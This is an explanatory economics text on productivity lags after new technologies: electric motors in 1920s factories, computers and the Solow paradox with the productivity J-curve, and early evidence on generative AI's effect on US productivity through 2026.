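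Output per worker seems to have depended on how far a mill electrified. Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills that used none. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water, the difference was about 1 per cent and could easily have been zero. This supports David's view that adding motors to an old system achieved little. But it is weaker evidence than the main result because it compares different mills, and the fully electric ones may have had better managers.

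These mills probably gained from electricity fairly soon after adopting it. The industry as a whole changed slowly because its mills adopted electricity at different times. Only 5 per cent used it in 1905, compared with 83 per cent in 1926.

### How much of the surge was due to electricity

Damron's results allow a rough check on David's claim that motors could account for 2.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Total factor productivity was about 11 per cent higher in fully electric mills than in mills with no electricity. If every American factory had gone from no electricity to fully electric during the 1920s, this would have added only about 1 percentage point a year to growth. The electric share of drive capacity rose by 25 percentage points, which implies about a quarter of a point a year.

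This calculation probably understates the effect. Damron found larger gains in other industries, where plants that electrified raised their output per worker by about a quarter. Many factories that already had motors in 1919 could still switch from group drive to unit drive. A comparison between factories also leaves out improvements that all of them shared, such as better machine tools. But even a gain of a quarter would add only about 0.6 points a year at the actual pace of electrification, so the other two effects would have to be very large for the total to reach 2.5.

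David and Wright thought electricity was only part of the explanation. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans moved to the United States each year. The war and then new laws largely stopped this migration, and by the early 1920s the hourly wages of industrial workers, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully. They raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often.

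Higher productivity could also have raised wages, although immigration fell before the surge began. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. In the 1920s the two tended to rise together in the same industries. David and Wright therefore believe that new factory methods and the changed labour market reinforced each other.

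New ways of organising production spread at the same time. The Ford Motor Company had developed its moving assembly line just before the First World War and openly explained it to other firms. Henry Ford said that modern industry could not run on belts and line shafts. If he was right, the gains from the electric motor cannot be cleanly separated from those of the assembly line, because many factories needed both.

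Other economists give electricity less credit. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer made new estimates of productivity growth in 38 industries from 1899 to 1941. They found that growth was lower than Kendrick had calculated, and that four "great inventions", including electricity, were important but less so than the economist Robert Gordon had argued. In an earlier abstract of their work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017), they went further and rejected the idea that spillovers from electricity had driven growth. They credited an American system that allowed new products and firms to displace old ones. The economist Richard Langlois takes a similar view of the 1920s in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4323* (2023).

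Both sides note that growth was spread across many industries, so that cannot settle the dispute. The two explanations also overlap, since new firms and new factories were the most likely to be fully electric. In Damron's summary, David and Bakker and colleagues estimate that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth from 1919 to 1929. His own results for individual factories fit the lower figure better.

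### How the starting date changes the lag

David's lag of about forty years depends on counting from the first power stations. The table counts to 1920, roughly when the surge began.

| Starting point | Year | Years until 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Faraday generates a current with a spinning copper disc | 1831 | 89 |
| First central power stations, by David's date | 1881 | 39 |
| Sprague introduces reliable motors of more than one horsepower | 1885 | 35 |
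| Niagara Falls begins to supply alternating current | 1895 | 25 |
| Power companies' generating capacity overtakes that of factories and other industrial plants | about 1914 | 6 |

Counting from Faraday's discovery includes fifty years in which no manufacturer could buy electricity from a power station. Most of that time was the delay between the discovery and a usable product. The productivity lag is better measured from 1881 or 1885, which makes it 35 to 39 years. The choice of starting date also matters for comparisons between generative AI and the dynamo, such as the one by Baily and colleagues.

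The six-year lag measures only how quickly manufacturers responded once they could buy cheap power. It is short partly because it starts after one of the main obstacles had gone. Six years may still overstate how long they needed to adapt, since the United States was at war for part of that time.

The lag also depends on the end date. It is 19 years instead of 39 if measured from the first power stations to the first local gains, which Fiszbein and colleagues report for 1900. A manufacturer near Niagara Falls and one in a town without a power line could therefore have waited very different lengths of time for gains from electricity.

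## Computers and American productivity from the 1970s to the 2000s

David wrote about the dynamo because computers puzzled the economists of his day. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973. It then grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year for two decades, while firms bought more and more computers. Growth picked up around 1995 and slowed again after 2004. This long wait followed by a surge of about ten years resembles the history of electric motors in factories, but economists still disagree about how much computers had to do with the slow growth or the surge.

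### The Solow paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow, who had argued with Friedman about policy lags in the 1960s, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Researchers had already looked for the missing gains, and the first studies, in the 1980s, found no connection between spending on information technology and productivity, according to the review by Dedrick et al. (2003).

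| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2016 | 1.3% |

The last two figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017). Ten years of growth at 2.8 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent leave output per hour about 14 per cent higher, so the surge made a lasting difference even though it ended.

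As with electricity, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. Engineers built the first integrated circuits in the late 1950s, more than 35 years before the productivity surge. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, 24 years before the surge, and IBM sold its first personal computer in 1981, 14 years before.

### A small share of the capital stock

One answer to Solow is that firms did not yet have enough computers to affect national productivity. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, puts computers at about 5 per cent of American business equipment in the late 1980s and at half that ten years earlier.

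Growth accounting, which multiplies each input's growth by its share of income, shows how little so few computers could do. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, studied about 600 large firms between 1987 and 1994. Computers accounted for about 1 per cent of the value these firms added, and the quantity of computer capital grew by about 25 per cent a year. If computers earned only what they cost, they added

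1% × 25% = 0.25 percentage points

a year to these firms' output growth. With half the share, as in the late 1970s, they would have added about half as much. To add a further full point a year, they would have had to earn five times what they cost.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that for this reason there was no paradox. They were probably right about the 1970s and most of the 1980s. Something else slowed productivity growth after 1973, and there were too few computers to make up for it. This explanation is also compatible with a long lag, since the lag includes the time it takes to build up enough of a technology to matter.

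It does not explain why researchers found so little even when they studied the businesses that used computers. One early study of 60 business units found no contribution to output. But when computers are about 1 per cent of a firm's costs, even twice the normal return changes its output by a fraction of a per cent, which a sample of 60 is too small to detect reliably.

### Making computers and using them

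By the late 1990s, computers were much more common and growth had picked up. Economists then tried to work out how much of the acceleration came from making computers and how much from using them.

Computer makers' productivity rose very quickly, partly because of how statisticians count their output. If a new computer sells for the same price as last year's but does twice the work, statisticians count it roughly as two of the old ones. Measured this way, computer prices fell by nearly 28 per cent a year between 1995 and 1998, so after three years the same money bought about 2.7 times as much computing. Computer factories used far fewer workers and machines for each unit of computing power, which raised the country's total factor productivity.

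Firms that used computers responded to the lower prices by buying more, which raised labour productivity by giving each worker more capital.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, concluded that the two channels together accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. The table gives their estimates in percentage points a year. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

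| Source of growth in output per hour | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Higher efficiency in making computers and chips | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Higher efficiency in the rest of the economy | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
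| Total | 1.53 | 2.57 | 1.04 |

Using computers contributed 0.45 points and making them contributed 0.26, together accounting for 0.71 of the 1.04 points. The basic result still held when Oliner and Sichel later extended their figures to 2001, after demand for technology had slumped.

Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh reached similar results with a different set of accounts. They found that labour productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1995 to 1998, over a percentage point faster than in the first half of the decade. Computer hardware contributed 0.46 points a year to output growth in the late 1990s, and software and communications equipment another 0.30. However, they found that the gains in total factor productivity were highly concentrated in the industries that made computers and semiconductors.

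Neither pair of economists tested whether computers were worth what their users paid for them. Growth accounting assumes that each type of capital earns what it costs, so it credits a firm that buys twice as many computers with extra output whether or not the firm produces any. If the computers had gone unused, the 0.45 points in the table would have been the same, and the estimate for efficiency in the rest of the economy would have been lower. That efficiency estimate is therefore the one to check for signs that computers changed how people worked. It rose by 0.41 points, but many other things could have raised it.

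Robert Gordon, the best-known sceptic, thought computers had little to do with that rise. He accepted that productivity had soared in the factories that made computers, but saw only limited evidence of extra gains among the firms that used them. In a 2000 article, he argued that, after allowing for the boom, productivity growth had not revived in the 88 per cent of the economy outside durable manufacturing. In a boom, firms work their existing staff and machines harder, so measured productivity rises for a while without any new technology.

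His objection was reasonable in 1999, when the economy had been booming for the whole period, but it became weaker over the next few years. The boom ended in a recession in 2001 and firms cut their spending on technology, yet productivity continued to grow quickly until about 2004. If the boom alone had caused the faster growth, productivity growth should have slowed when the boom ended.

### Evidence from large firms

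National statistics combine firms that used computers well with firms that wasted them, so Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on individual companies. A market research company had surveyed about 25,000 sites belonging to the thousand largest American firms, listed the computers in use and estimated their market value. Brynjolfsson and Hitt matched the survey to the firms' published accounts. The firms in their sample produced about 15 per cent of American output and were split between manufacturing and services, though most banks and insurers were left out.

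For each firm, they calculated how much output had grown beyond what ordinary capital and labour would explain. They then tested whether this extra growth was higher in firms whose computer capital had grown faster. They compared changes over one year, such as 1987 to 1988, and over longer periods of up to seven years. If a computer makes a firm more productive only after it has retrained its staff and changed its procedures, a one-year comparison will include the purchase but miss most of the benefit.

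The table shows the estimated gain in output from 10 per cent more computer capital. If computers earned only what they cost, the gain would be about 0.1 per cent.

| Length of comparison | Number of comparisons | Gain in output | Gain after allowing for year and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,936 | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 2 years | 3,364 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 3 years | 2,775 | 0.01% | −0.04% |
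| 4 years | 2,190 | 0.23% | 0.12% |
| 5 years | 1,606 | 0.24% | 0.18% |
| 6 years | 1,020 | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| 7 years | 488 | 0.28% | 0.22% |

The final version of the study, *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), covered 527 firms and reported that the contribution of computers to productivity was up to five times greater over five to seven years than over one year.

They thought the extra return came from organisational changes that firms made alongside their investments in computers. One wholesaler they describe computerised its inventory and then reorganised how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity then grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter. It held much less of each product but stocked more products, so its total inventory hardly changed and did not reflect the improvement.

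Some of the return could have come from spending that the data left out. The survey counted only hardware, and software and support staff can cost up to five times as much as the hardware. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt allowed generously for such costs, and for computers the survey had missed, each dollar still returned about $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run.

The evidence for a delay is weaker than the evidence for a high return. Survey data on computers contain errors, which can be nearly as large as the actual change over one year and so push the estimated effect towards zero. Over seven years the actual change is much bigger and the errors matter less, so the estimate rises even if computers raise productivity immediately.

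Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this by replacing each firm's recorded computer purchases with predictions based on other information, such as the type of computer network it already had. With this correction, the gain from 10 per cent more computer capital was 0.20 per cent over one year, 0.34 over three, 0.19 over five and 0.36 over seven. These estimates are imprecise, but they show a high return from the start and no steady rise. A different equation that did not treat labour as a separate input did show a steady rise. If successful firms simply invested more in everything, the gain from research and development spending might also be expected to rise with the length of the comparison, but it did not.

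One firm can also gain at the expense of another, as when a retailer uses its computers to win customers from a rival. The country then gains little. Still, the returns appear in data that end in 1994, before the national surge began. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* also notes that the link between computers and productivity emerged well before it showed in the national figures. Fiszbein and colleagues found similar early gains from electricity near hydroelectric plants, before the surge of the 1920s.

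### Industries that invested early

Susanto Basu and John Fernald used industry data to look for the delay. If firms have to reorganise before they benefit from computers, productivity should grow fastest in industries that invested heavily some years ago, and more slowly in industries that are investing heavily now, because their staff are busy installing and learning the new systems.

In 2003 Basu and Fernald, with two British colleagues, found that total factor productivity in the United States accelerated in the late 1990s mainly in industries that used information technology, and more in those that had built up a lot of it in the 1980s. Among industries with similar past investment, those that were increasing their use fastest in the late 1990s had slower productivity growth. In 2007 they reported the same pattern a decade later, with investment in the 1990s and productivity in the 2000s.

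These results are hard to reconcile with Gordon's view that the gains hardly spread beyond computer makers. They also support a delay more directly than the firm data do, because errors in measuring computers would not make current investment look harmful. But the samples contain only a few dozen industries, and the industries that bought computers early may have had better prospects anyway. In British industries, however, past investment in information technology did not predict productivity growth.

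Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs estimated the timing year by year in research published on 1 July 2026. Zhao Ying's *The "Time Lag" from Innovation to a Productivity Boom*, an article in Chinese on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the main results. When an industry's investment in information and communications technology rose by one percentage point relative to its capital stock, the effect on its measured productivity growth was:

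| Time since the investment | Effect on productivity growth |
|---|---|
| First four years | Slightly negative |
| About year 8 | Clearly positive |
| About year 12 | Peak of about 0.6 percentage points |

An industry that raised its investment in 1984 would thus have seen a slight drag until 1988, a clear gain by 1992 and the largest gain around 1996. That timing fits the national surge well. But because heavy investment began in the early 1980s and the whole economy was entering a boom twelve years later, anything else that helped these industries in the late 1990s could look like a twelve-year lag. This is difficult to rule out with only one wave of computerisation to study.

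Zhao also lists reasons for the delay that have little to do with reorganising a firm. Communications equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s, helped by a 1996 law that opened up the American telecommunications market. Email and mobile phones are of little use until other people have them too, and they became common in the United States only in the second half of the decade. Even a firm that had reorganised by 1985 would have had to wait for its customers and suppliers to go online.

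### How the productivity J-curve works

While a firm reorganises, official statistics can also misstate its productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the size and direction of this error.

A hypothetical firm can produce 100 units a year with its present staff and machines. One year it assigns a tenth of its staff to redesign its work around new computers, so it produces only 90. The next year those employees return to their normal work, and the firm produces 105 with the same staff and machines.

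| | Before | Redesign year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Value of the redesign work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Use of the new work system | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| True inputs | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| Recorded productivity | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 101.9 |

In the redesign year, recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent, although nobody has become less productive. A tenth of the staff are developing a better way of working, which this example values at its cost but the statistics leave out. If they had spent the year building a machine worth 10, statisticians would have counted it as output.

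The error then reverses. The firm now uses the new system as well as its staff and machines, but the statistics do not include the system as an input. Suppose its use is worth 3 a year, enough to cover interest and the system's gradual loss of value as the business changes. True productivity is then 1.9 per cent higher than before the redesign, but recorded productivity is 5 per cent higher than before the redesign and almost 17 per cent higher than in the year of the redesign.

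The same reasoning works for a whole economy. Let Y be recorded output and I the value of unrecorded intangible investment, such as the redesign work. True output is Y + I, and intangible investment makes up a share η of it:

η = I ÷ (Y + I)

The growth of true output is a weighted average of the growth of its two parts, where g stands for a growth rate:

growth of true output = (1 − η) × g(Y) + η × g(I)

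The inputs need correcting too. Let s be labour's share of recorded output. Its share of the larger true output is only (1 − η)s, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, both recorded and intangible. To keep the formula simple, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors assume that the two kinds of capital grow at the same rate, g(K). With g(L) for the growth of hours worked,

growth of true inputs = (1 − η)s × g(L) + [1 − (1 − η)s] × g(K)

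Official total factor productivity growth, g(A), is g(Y) − s × g(L) − (1 − s) × g(K). Subtracting true inputs from true output and substituting this in gives

true productivity growth = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

so the official figure is too low by

error = η × [g(I) − g(K) − g(A)]

Suppose intangible investment is 4 per cent of true output and growing by 25 per cent a year, while capital grows by 4 per cent and official productivity by 1 per cent. Official growth is then too low by 0.04 × (25 − 4 − 1) = 0.8 percentage points. Years later, when firms have finished most of the redesign, intangible investment might grow by only 1 per cent a year, capital by 5 per cent and official productivity by 2 per cent. The same calculation gives 0.04 × (1 − 5 − 2) = −0.24, so official growth is now too high by 0.24 percentage points. On a graph, official growth minus true growth dips below zero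 and later rises above it, which gives the J-curve its name.

The error that intangible investment causes in measured productivity growth depends mainly on whether that investment is growing faster than capital, so a large amount of it does not by itself cause a large error. Syverson finds that American spending on research and development has been so steady for decades that the unrecorded investment accompanying it hardly distorts measured productivity growth.

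### The estimate of 15.9 per cent

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated in *The Productivity J-Curve* that American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017, once they allowed for the intangible investment that goes with computer hardware and software. The gap had built up over almost fifty years, so it adds about 0.3 percentage points to average annual growth. Syverson's figures for 2016 put the gap at 12.4 per cent for software and 3.7 per cent for hardware.

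Nobody can observe intangible investment directly, so they inferred it from share prices. If investors value a firm at $10 more for each extra dollar of computers it owns, and the computers are worth $1, the other $9 may be the value of the training, software and new procedures that go with them. They had no firm-level computer data of their own, so they based the $10 on earlier research that had estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20.

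The result depends heavily on this ratio. If it were $2 instead of $10, the intangible part would be $1 instead of $9, and the adjustment would shrink from 15.9 per cent to a little under 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the ratio stayed the same for decades, although a firm that bought a mainframe in 1975 may have needed quite different training and reorganisation from one that bought laptops in 2010.

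Share prices can also mislead. A well-managed company may buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, and a company that dominates its market may be worth a lot because it can charge high prices. The method would count the extra value in both cases as intangible capital created by computers. Goldman Sachs's figures suggest much less intangible capital. By Zhao's account, each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of further investment, about two-thirds of it in software and databases. If the right figure were $1.70 instead of $9, the adjustment would be about 3 per cent.

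*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share-price relationship from data on listed firms in five countries between 2006 and 2020, rather than assuming a figure. It found that software alone caused official figures to understate American productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. The errors in France, Germany, Japan and Britain were much smaller. The researchers think American firms spent more on developing software and reorganising around it. But a few American technology companies also became extremely valuable in those years, and the researchers cannot tell from share prices alone how much of that value came from better ways of working and how much from a lack of competition. They also had to estimate each firm's software from the average for its industry, which makes the software results less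 certain than the others.

The J-curve does not explain the timing of the Solow paradox well, even if the 15.9 per cent is right. Syverson reports that correcting official statistics for intangible investment makes the slowdown after 2004 larger. If the surge after 1995 had been the late part of a J-curve, official statistics would have overstated growth during the surge, and the correction would have made the slowdown look milder. Intangible investment was apparently still growing fast during the surge, so true productivity growth was even higher than the official figure. The delay that Basu and Fernald found may still be real, but it would have to come mainly from firms learning to use computers well, and less from mismeasurement.

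### Benefits outside the statistics

Official statistics may also have missed the benefits that computers brought to customers. If every bank installs cash machines at about the same time, for example, customers save a trip to the counter, but competition keeps any one bank from charging much more, and recorded output hardly changes. Statisticians find a cheaper product much easier to measure than a more convenient one, and managers whom Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed in 1997 ranked better products and new customers above cost savings as reasons for buying computers.

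Such benefits were surely real, but statistics had never fully captured the benefits of new technologies, including electric light and antibiotics. Mismeasurement could explain the slow growth from 1973 to 1995 only if the amount missed each year had increased sharply around 1973 and then shrunk around 1995, just as the internet was making more services free. Economists have tested this explanation more thoroughly for the slowdown after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies that used different methods and data, and all four concluded that mismeasurement was not the main cause.

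### The end of the surge

Gordon came to see the decade after 1995 as a one-off interruption of a long decline in productivity growth. Frey's account of the gains in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) fits this view. People replaced slow ways of finding or sending information, such as a trip to the library, with fast ones, and once most offices had switched, there was little left to gain. On this view, computers resemble the light bulb more than the dynamo in Baily and colleagues' comparison, because they raised the level of productivity but did not raise its growth rate for long.

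Evidence from other countries suggests that this cannot be the full explanation. Productivity growth fell after 2004 in 28 of the 29 other countries for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues had figures, from an average of 2.3 per cent a year to 1.1 per cent. Much of western Europe had no surge in the late 1990s, so it had no temporary gain from computers to lose. The financial crisis was not solely to blame either, because the slowdown remains in almost all these countries when 2008 and 2009 are left out.

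## Generative AI since 2022

Productivity growth was still slow in most rich countries in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text or computer code on request. OpenAI's models were already available, but Baily and colleagues point out that people had to use them through computer programs or a website meant for developers. With ChatGPT, they could type a request in ordinary language. Four years later, a large minority of American workers use such tools, though few use them every day. American productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but the growth picked up before many firms had adopted AI.

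### How many firms and workers use it

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about 20% to almost 90%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports results from a Census Bureau survey of firms and a survey of individuals. Baily and colleagues cite figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the Pew Research Center. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that four institutions, including the Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England, ran with identical questions.

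| Survey | Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, most of them small | End of 2025 | 18% |
| McKinsey | Firms, many of them large | November 2025 | 88% |
| Atlanta Fed and partners | Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Pew Research Center | Workers who use AI for at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |

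Firm size explains much of the range. Suppose an economy has one firm with 900 employees, which uses AI, and nine firms with 10 employees each, which do not. Ten per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of employees work for a firm that does. The Census Bureau's survey of 200,000 representative firms counts each firm equally, so it is closer to the first measure.

Adoption has risen fast. The Census Bureau's adoption rate grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, after which a change in method made later figures hard to compare. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that the personal computer had reached only about 20 per cent three years after IBM released its first model.

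But a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, stressed this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They noted that the 40 per cent in Bick and colleagues' survey spent so little time with the tools that AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, the gain to the whole economy is

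0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% at the low end and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875% at the high end

Such a gain, spread over two years, would be hard to see in national statistics.

Use of generative AI has grown since 2024 but is still shallow. Only about 10 per cent of workers use AI at work every day, according to a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026, summarised in Chinese in JRJ's *Fed Paper Reveals the Reality Gap Behind the AI Boom* (2026). Firms tend to use AI in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where a gain might lead to further inventions.

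### The newest official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 5 November 2026 that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the American economy, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3 per cent.

One quarter is weak evidence of the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in August, gives the figures for the four quarters before it.

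| Quarter | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 5.2% |
| October to December 2025 | 1.6% |
| January to March 2026 | 0.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 1.4% |
| July to September 2026 | 3.6% |

The bureau also revises these numbers. It first put growth in early 2026 at 0.3 per cent. The last four rows of the table imply growth of about 1.8 per cent over the year, but by November the bureau's figure was 2.1 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), so it must have revised some of the earlier quarters upwards again.

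Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 per cent between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.1 per cent, so the recent rate is high only by comparison with the weak years before the pandemic.

### Is AI already in the data?

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. AI is still likely to have large and lasting effects eventually, according to the paper.

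The timing supports doubts that generative AI caused the recent rise in US productivity growth. Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group finds growth of about 2.2 per cent a year from mid-2022, so the faster growth began several months before ChatGPT's release. Another possible cause, he suggests, is that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates during the pandemic, which may have moved workers to places where they produced more. Very few firms used AI at the time, only 3.7 per cent in September 2023 according to the Census Bureau's survey. Even if those firms produced a tenth of national output and AI had made each of them 5 per cent more productive, the total gain would have been 0.5 per cent, less than the extra growth of a single year.

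AI could still have become important later, and Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it has. In February 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and that the economy was moving from the costly early part of the productivity J-curve to the later part, where firms benefit. His figure for 2025 was an estimate, made before the official one was available. By August the bureau put growth at 2.1 per cent, the average rate since 2019, which removes most of the jump he wanted to explain.

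Another way to look for AI is to compare industries. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) covers publishing, software, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with a usual 7.7 per cent. The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of American workers, but by the blog's figures each of them produced about four times as much as the average worker in early 2024, so the sector makes up roughly 7 per cent of output. The extra growth of 6 points would then have added

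7% × 6 = 0.4 percentage points

to growth in national output per worker, which was 2.2 per cent that year against an average of 1.2 per cent since 2010.

That is a large contribution from a small sector, but it may be weak evidence of gains among AI's users. The sector includes companies that sell AI and rent out computing power, and a data centre full of new chips produces a great deal with very few staff. Computer factories similarly accounted for much of the productivity growth of the late 1990s. The figure also covers only a single year.

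If AI were making its users more productive, productivity growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries into high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the high-exposure group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but it had done so for years, and the gap had not clearly widened.

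Syverson made a similar comparison using actual adoption rates. He measured how much more each sector added to national productivity growth in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Sectors where more firms used AI tended to improve more, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply even though few firms had adopted AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson calls this "thin statistical ice". The comparison also starts in 2019, so a sector that did well in 2020 and 2021 may simply have had more money to spend on AI in 2025.

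Spending on AI is much easier to find in the national accounts than gains from using it. According to JRJ's summary, Carollo and colleagues count plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. Construction adds to output while it lasts, whether or not the finished centres make anyone more productive. About half the money goes to imports, so construction adds less to output than the total suggests.

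### What firms report

Company surveys can pick up gains that are too small or too recent to affect national figures. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and his co-authors, is the source of the 69 per cent in the table above. It surveyed nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance directors and other senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent of the firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only about an hour and a half a week.

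Managers expected larger gains over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 per cent in total, or a little under 0.5 per cent a year. That would be a respectable addition to national growth of about 2 per cent. But they are guessing about a technology that most of them hardly use, so the forecast may be too high or too low.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of American executives, is slightly more positive. The executives reported that AI had already raised productivity, mainly through new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived, which could mean that managers exaggerate or that service improves before sales do.

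Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021 to study the longer-term effects of an older kind of AI. This industrial AI includes cameras that spot faulty parts and software that predicts when a machine will fail. Businesses that adopted it became less productive and less profitable at first. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all of which suggests that they were rearranging production. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

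Older businesses lost the most. About a third of the losses came from dropping established management practices, such as tracking production targets, when the new systems arrived. A firm might avoid this part of the losses when it reorganises.

The size of the early loss is much less certain. A simple comparison gave a fall in productivity of about 1.3 percentage points. When McElheran and her co-authors corrected for the fact that firms with more to gain from AI are more likely to adopt it, the estimate rose to as much as 60 points. Few businesses could survive such a fall, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The later gains may be overstated because they apply only to businesses that survived. If the least successful adopters closed, the average for the rest would rise even if AI had helped none of them.

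### More code, but not many more programs

Generative AI should show its effects first in software, because programmers adopted it early and computers can check much of the work. In a 2026 study, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while the number of software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match.

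A bottleneck could produce these numbers. Suppose a company's programmers write 10 changes a week, and the people who review, test and approve them can handle 13. With AI, the programmers write 28. Coding rises by 180 per cent, but releases rise by only 30 per cent, from 10 to 13 a week, and the other 15 changes join a queue. Speeding up coding further would only lengthen the queue. To release more, the company has to speed up its reviews, which may mean new testing tools, different rules about who approves what, or fewer checks on unimportant changes.

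Some of the gap may have other causes. Programmers who can write code with little effort may try more ideas and abandon most of them, which could be sensible. AI may also write longer code for the same task. And 180 per cent is the top of a range, so comparing it with 30 per cent gives the largest estimate of the loss.

If the company fixes its reviews, it may then run short of customers, which is one interpretation of the download figures. People have limited time to try new software, and a program that nobody uses adds nothing to the economy's useful output, however quickly somebody wrote it.

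Soto and colleagues explain the difference between experiments and national statistics in the same way. Researchers usually measure how quickly someone finishes one task, such as writing a piece of code or answering a customer. The firm gains as much as the experiment suggests only if the rest of its work can keep up. Electric motors had a similar limitation when factory owners attached them to old line shafts.

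### The case for a shorter lag

People have adopted generative AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors, which took almost forty years to account for half of factory drive capacity.

One reason is that most users need no new equipment. A factory owner in 1900 had good reason to keep a working steam engine, but a law firm can use a chatbot on the computers it already owns. To use invented prices, suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and an employee $6,000. The subscription pays for itself if it saves her 0.5 per cent of her time, or about 50 minutes a month. With a threshold this low, a firm can try the technology before it knows whether it works.

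The cost of running AI has also fallen quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task that cost $1 of computing would cost about 1 cent after four years, even on the same chips. Chips have also improved. By Baily and colleagues' figures, a $349 graphics chip in 2007 did 0.3 trillion calculations a second and a $299 one in 2024 did 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by 98 per cent.

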